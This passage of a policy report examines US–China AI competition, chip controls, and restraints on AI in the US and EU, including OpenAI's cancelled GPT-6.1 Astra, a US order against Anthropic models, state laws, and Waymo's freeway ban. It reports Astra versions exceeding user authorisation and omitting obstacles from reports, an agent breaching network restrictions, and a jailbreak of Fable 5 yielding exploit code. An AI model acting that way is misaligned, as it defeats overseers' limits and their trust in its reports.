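The figure affects how long a slowdown could last. If it is right and every American lab stopped training stronger models tomorrow, Chinese labs would need about 13 months to reach today's American level by their own efforts. With copying they might need 6.5 months, but copying can't take them past the models they copy. A 6.5-month lead could therefore cover a complete halt of between 6.5 and 13 months, or a longer partial slowdown. If efficiency explains most of the difference, 6.5 months is the safer estimate.

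Much less knowledge passes from the US to China through open releases, because American companies keep their best models closed. OpenAI published an open model in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. It scored 139.6 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5 scored 150. DeepSeek had openly released a model with about the same score as OpenAI's open model seven months earlier, so Chinese labs could learn little new from OpenAI's release.

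Theft would transfer capabilities most suddenly, although a thief would still need chips to run the stolen model and expertise to build the next one. A researcher hired from an American lab brings methods but no finished model, and chip controls can't stop her from moving. Neither theft nor hiring has an estimate comparable to the one for distillation. Both would help China less during an American slowdown, since there would be fewer new advances to take.

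### What chip controls do

The US restricts sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and China can't easily replace either. Huawei's best AI chip is about half as powerful as Nvidia's four-year-old H100, Heffernan reports, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. An estimated 26% of the chips that China's main foundry makes with its leading process work, compared with 90% at its Taiwanese rival TSMC. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is also scarce. Epoch AI expects Huawei's total chip output in 2026 to provide less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia ships, according to ServerNews.

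Chinese companies get around the chip controls by smuggling chips and by renting them in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress estimates that renting will give China 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, almost a third of its total. Washington has recently tightened the rental rules, and Reuters reported that Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which develops GLM, had delayed releases for lack of chips. American labs have also made distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware links both measures to China's weaker showing this autumn, but American labs released much better models in the same months, so the gap might have widened anyway.

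The controls give the US time for a slowdown, and the Institute's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. An advantage of 16 to 1 is four doublings, so if it corresponds to a 13-month lead, each doubling adds about three months. Letting China double its training power would shorten the US lead by roughly three months, before counting any distillation. This assumes that every doubling adds the same amount, which nobody has shown.

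They also give China a reason to build its own industry. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese chips will make up nearly 90% of AI chip sales in China in 2026, up from 45% in 2025. But TrendForce expects shipments of Chinese chips to grow by only about 83%. If both figures are right, Chinese buyers will get weaker chips, and slightly fewer of them, than in 2025.

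Beijing is partly responsible for that shortage. The US has considered licences for Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H100, since January, but Chinese regulators have required new state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic chips. China is accepting slower AI development now in return for independence later. If Beijing believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would win everything, it would be more likely to buy every chip it could.

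### Whether China is racing to the same goal

The Chinese government's published plans support the view of Rendall and colleagues that China is not yet racing to superintelligence. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, focuses on getting AI adopted quickly. It sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

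China's companies are more ambitious. Tang Jie, who co-founded Zhipu, said his company could match Anthropic's Fable before the first quarter of 2027. By some estimates, investment by China's largest technology firms is growing by more than 80% a year, slightly faster than in the US. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, says President Xi Jinping sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power. Chinese companies can keep closing in on American ones even if Beijing isn't aiming for superintelligence.

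The Chinese government does restrain AI, mostly at the point of release. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public generative AI that could influence opinion. Reviewers focus mainly on political content. The rules exempt models that a company uses only internally, so they slow deployment slightly and training hardly at all. They resemble the audits in Amodei's plan more than his speed limit. Chinese labs have stayed within months of American ones under these rules, which is some evidence that a country can require checks before release without losing its competitive position, although nobody knows how the labs would have done without them.

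Chinese officials' fears also differ from Amodei's. According to Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026), Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's political system, and that Claude and GPT make it easier to find and exploit software flaws. These worries about what enemies do with AI are good reasons for control at home, and also for catching up.

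On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers running restricted models overseas, but it exempts technology that is already public and lets foreigners keep using Chinese AI through websites and apps. The controls would not slow AI inside China, but they suggest that Beijing thinks it has technology worth protecting. On 3 November, the economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. If those standards cover training, they could become China's first real limit on AI development, but no text has yet settled whether they will.

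The third was *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it weakens the claim that Chinese leaders regard loss of control as an American fantasy. Fear of losing control could make mutual restraint attractive to both countries.

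### Chinese responses to American calls for a slowdown

In public, China has dismissed the American calls. When Amodei's first pacing essay appeared in September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering" would only hamper global governance of AI. Chinese experts told Global Times (2026) that the debate was a "silent AI Cold War", meant to contain China through technological barriers and rules that others write. They noted that Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million and had given $40 million to a group campaigning for tighter chip controls. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, added that demands for outside evaluators would raise barriers in the name of safety.

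The charge is partly fair. Amodei openly wants to widen the American lead while seeking an agreement, and a Chinese reader can hardly be expected to see tighter chip controls as a neutral safety measure. The charge is weaker against the evaluators, who would slow American companies first. Global Times also cites no evidence that the danger is invented, and its experts call for dialogue and common standards, which would make little sense if there were no danger.

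Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) responds to a report of 4 June in which Anthropic asked leading labs to slow or pause together if they could verify each other's compliance. The commentary accurately reports that Anthropic never proposed to stop alone. It also points out that Anthropic had filed to sell shares three days before the report and released Fable 5 five days after it. It suggests that the warnings may also serve as advertising, because the figures that show the danger also show investors how good the models are. Most of the critics it quotes are American, including David Sacks, so this suspicion is not confined to China.

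### The talks and what verification would need

Trump and Xi met in September and again in November. Before the meetings, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Paul Triolo, a technology-policy adviser, who thought any agreement was "a long way" off. He said Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but the two sides had no shared view of the government's role, which models to test, or how to test them. The most likely area of agreement was preventing criminals and terrorists from using AI against banks or power grids.

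After the September summit, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, in Shenzhen, Trump said the two countries had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he didn't specify any. In its account, China said that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this. Nothing either government announced limits model training, requires tests before release or changes the chip controls. An incident channel could still be useful if a swarm of agents escaped from one country's lab, because the other country might otherwise mistake it for an attack.

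A limit on development would have to be verified, and the Fudan University commentary gives three reasons why that is hard. Companies can train models secretly in private data centres, and outsiders can't detect a better algorithm. The technology might pass through several generations while diplomats negotiated. Thousands of start-ups and universities also work on AI, so no agreement could cover everyone. The last objection is the weakest, because few start-ups or universities have the chips to train a frontier model. For now, an agreement on the largest data centres in the US and China would cover nearly all frontier training.

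Inspectors would first have to know how many chips each country has and where they are. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's stock could be several times too high or too low, mainly because of smuggling and chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk recommends making cloud companies identify their customers, which would help enforce both chip controls and an agreement. The controls make chips harder to count, because companies with smuggled chips have reason to hide them.

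To find out what the chips were doing, inspectors would also need either people inside the data centres or tamper-proof records of large training runs, along with some access to models that companies use only internally. Both countries would resist this. In May the Pentagon agreed with eight American firms to run their AI on classified networks, which the United States will not open to Chinese inspectors. Neither country has independent inspectors whom the other trusts, and the two have not agreed on a standard for inspectors to apply.

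How hard it would be to check compliance depends on what the two countries agree to. Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, so a rule on testing public models would be fairly easy to check. A cap on the largest training runs would require chip counts and inspections. The speed limit on self-improving AI that Amodei wants would be harder still to check, because inspectors would have to judge how much of a lab's research its own models were doing.

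## Restraints tried in the United States and Europe

The United States and China have not agreed on any limit to AI development, so every restraint so far has been domestic. In the US, companies have withheld models, the federal government has forced two models offline, and states and towns have restricted driverless cars and data centres. The European Union (EU) has instead postponed rules it had already passed. Most of the US model delays lasted weeks, while China's best models were probably six to nine months behind, so any effect on the US lead would be hard to see.

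### OpenAI's cancelled model

OpenAI held back its flagship model, Astra, twice in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model with such capabilities may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI added safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. Paying customers were to follow within days, but only a small group of trusted testers would get the strongest hacking abilities. The delay lasted at most about four weeks.

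The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but cancelled the release in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy but fell short on staying within what the user had authorised and on telling the user what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it could carry on with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. The improvement and the fault are probably connected, because an agent that pushes through obstacles finishes more of its work but can also push through limits that someone set on purpose.

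OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra, and could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

The wait did no visible damage to OpenAI's position. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model scores 5.5 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. Companies choose which results to publish at launch, but OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which suggests that the wait did not deter investors.

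It is less clear whether the wait improved safety. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Poor reporting was one reason OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may still be better than the cancelled one, since OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra instead.

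OpenAI kept refining the underlying model after cancelling the release, but a separate incident did interrupt development. After an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, OpenAI stopped the training run and temporarily halted other training and testing in which its most capable systems used tools. It resumed only after cutting the models off from the internet. This interruption was closer to the pause demanded in the 2023 open letter than the cancelled launch was, but Bloomberg calls it brief and does not say how many days it lasted.

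### The order against two Anthropic models

The US government imposed a much blunter restraint in June. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

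The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026), although an official confirmed it to Bloomberg (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Most of what outsiders know about its grounds therefore comes from Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

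Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from China. But Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger, and the government evidently thought the models had risks that needed fixing. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work on those risks had "yielded significant progress".

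On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Some restraints remained after the order ended. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. The company promised to give the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before a broad release. This testing could delay launches.

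Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judges that the market returned to where it had been before the order. The lasting damage, though unmeasured, may be to foreign customers' trust, because they learned that Washington can take away an American model without notice. A foreign bank now has a reason to keep a backup, perhaps a Chinese open-weight model it can run on its own computers.

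Other companies also disliked how the government had acted. OpenAI got permission to begin a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. It argued that applying the standard behind the June order to every company would halt essentially all new frontier model releases. That may be exaggerated, but nobody outside the government could say what the standard was. An unpredictable order can discourage investment even if it lasts only 19 days, much as unclear rules discouraged European research on genetically modified crops.

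### State laws and the White House accord

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, and six companies have signed an accord with the White House. None of these requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model.

| Rule | Start | Main requirements | Could it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Only if a company's own framework calls for delay |
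| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Hardly |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Only if a bad audit persuades a company to wait |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal safety teams, outside auditors, minimum standards for internal controls | Only if a company chooses to wait |

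California's law requires each large developer to write its own safety framework, and the state can fine a company that breaks it. This could delay a model's release, because a company that has promised to withhold a model with certain dangerous abilities has a legal reason to keep its word. But the company decides what to promise, and it can weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons.

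New York came closer to a real restraint. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's changes removed that ban. The final law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and fines them at most $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers, so the fine alone would not make a company postpone a valuable product.

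Opponents of state AI laws say that different rules in every state would burden American companies and help China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York has since begun registering the developers that its law will cover.

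The objection would be stronger if the states' requirements conflicted. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day limit too. Differences in how the laws define an incident will create some legal work, but little of it should fall on the people who train models. California's law has applied throughout 2026, and the American lead in models has probably grown since the summer. Nobody knows how large the lead would be without the law, so it may have done some harm, but any harm must have been small compared with the other influences on the lead.

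The White House accord has closer deadlines. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors can work while a company trains its next model, so hiring them need not slow the company down. They might find a problem that persuades the company to wait, as OpenAI's own testers did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the accord lets the company decide whether to do so.

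### Waymo's cars on California freeways

Rules on the use of AI can take effect much faster. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from driving or testing its driverless cars on the state's freeways. Two incidents led to the order, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

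The California DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways because the company had failed to fix a known fault. Waymo began freeway rides in California in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026, partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). It recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July. Before the DMV lifts the bar, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

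Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, which seems to count against the bar. But that figure averages many roads and situations, and a car can be much safer than a person on an ordinary street and still fail to recognise a closed lane. Most of the evidence must also come from city streets, because freeway rides for the public are so new. Freeway crashes do more harm because speeds are higher, as a Waymo engineer told Baron in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

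Raw crash counts are a poor argument for barring Waymo from freeways. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California in 2026, as of 19 November. But Waymo is by far the largest robotaxi company, and the count does not show who was at fault. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per mile has been falling.

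The 82% figure allows only a rough estimate of how many extra injury crashes the bar causes. It means Waymo's cars would have 18 injury crashes where human drivers would have 100. Suppose the bar moves 5 million miles of freeway travel to human drivers, who have one injury crash per million miles. They would have five crashes where Waymo would have had about one, so the bar would cause roughly four more. Both inputs are invented, because the published rates do not include Waymo's freeway mileage or the human crash rate on the same freeways. The estimate is also too high if some passengers take a Waymo on city streets instead.

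The bar removes the chance of a car hitting a road crew at freeway speed. One such crash could kill several workers who had not chosen to take the risk, so the bar is easy to defend while the fault remains. Once Waymo has fixed the fault, further delay would probably cause injuries and prevent very few, so it matters how quickly the DMV reviews the company's evidence.

Waymo may lose some business to Uber and Lyft in California, because avoiding freeways can make rides longer. It also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority. Its cars still serve city streets in 15 metropolitan areas, and it can test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, said in the same weeks that it would put another 200 on the road by the end of 2026. The bar therefore restrains one company rather than American driverless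 technology as a whole, and other American companies are most likely to benefit.

### Limits on data centres

Local restraints could affect national computing power most when they apply to data centres. Residents object to higher electricity prices, water use, noise and the loss of land more often than to AI itself. Developers can address some of these objections while slowing AI very little, by paying for their own power supply, using cooling systems that need less water, or building on old industrial land. Navigator Research's poll suggests that voters prefer such conditions to a halt.

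Developers cancelled at least 25 American data-centre projects in 2025 after local opposition, according to Heatmap Pro, a service that tracks energy projects. Together, the projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Neither estimate measures how much capacity the country lost, because a developer that gives up on one site may build at another.

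The 4.7 gigawatts are about a tenth of the 49-gigawatt power shortfall that American data centres could face in 2028, so some of the cancelled projects might have stood idle for lack of electricity even without local opposition. The United States also received most of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, when more than 100 communities already had moratoriums, so local limits had not ended its lead in computing by then. But most of the new chips probably went into buildings that local governments had approved before the moratoriums, so the effect may come later.

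A statewide limit is more serious than a local one because a developer cannot avoid it by moving to the next county. The most important example is Governor Greg Abbott's announcement that Texas would stop issuing permits, because the industry had planned to build so much there. Developers can still go to other states, but they need sites with enough power, and a new grid connection can take years. If several large states also stopped issuing permits, the effect would begin to resemble the national moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want.

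Such limits work slowly. In Ireland, the grid operator, EirGrid, in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin from early 2022 because the grid there was short of capacity. But data centres' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 18% in 2022 to 22% in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, as companies expanded sites that already had connections. A similar halt in the US would probably have little effect on the American lead in AI in the first two years, and a larger effect after that.

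### The delay to the EU AI Act

The EU has postponed part of its AI Act to become more competitive. The Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Suppliers must assess the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delays of up to 16 months for uses such as hiring and up to 12 months for AI in regulated products.

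In July 2025, large European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were hurting Europe's ability to compete. The Commission also had a practical reason to delay enforcement, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late.

More than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider package of changes to digital law, calling it the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Their main answer to the competitiveness argument is that a delay will leave people wrongly rejected by an AI system for a job or a loan without protection for longer. A later start to the Act's duties also lets more high-risk systems escape them altogether, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless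 the supplier later changes their design significantly.

The gain in competitiveness from the delay is uncertain. The delay applies to duties on the use of AI, not to those on developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, so it will do little to help Europe build frontier models. It could help European firms adopt AI faster, which matters more than invention if Jeffrey Ding is right. But American and Chinese suppliers get the same relief when they sell in Europe. Young European companies may benefit most, because they depend more on customers at home, as they probably did under the EU's privacy law. The high-risk duties had not yet begun, so they can explain Europe's existing lag only if companies held back in anticipation.

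### No comparison country and little time

None of these cases has a proper comparison. No one can observe what would have happened in the United States if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra on time or Fable 5 had stayed online in June, and China differs from the US in too many ways to serve as a substitute. Comparing states would be easier, but Waymo removed the best opportunity when it also stopped its freeway rides outside California. Comparing American counties that did and did not restrict data centres would show where developers went, but not whether the country as a whole ended up with less computing power.

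California's AI law is only eleven months old, New York's and Illinois's have not taken effect, and Europe's high-risk duties may not apply to anyone until December 2027. The restraints that have already ended were the easiest to bear. OpenAI had an older model to sell while it fixed the new one, and the government dropped its order against Anthropic within three weeks. A restraint that threatened a company's survival or the national lead would have met much more resistance, so the mild effects seen so far are poor evidence of what a year-long limit on training would do.
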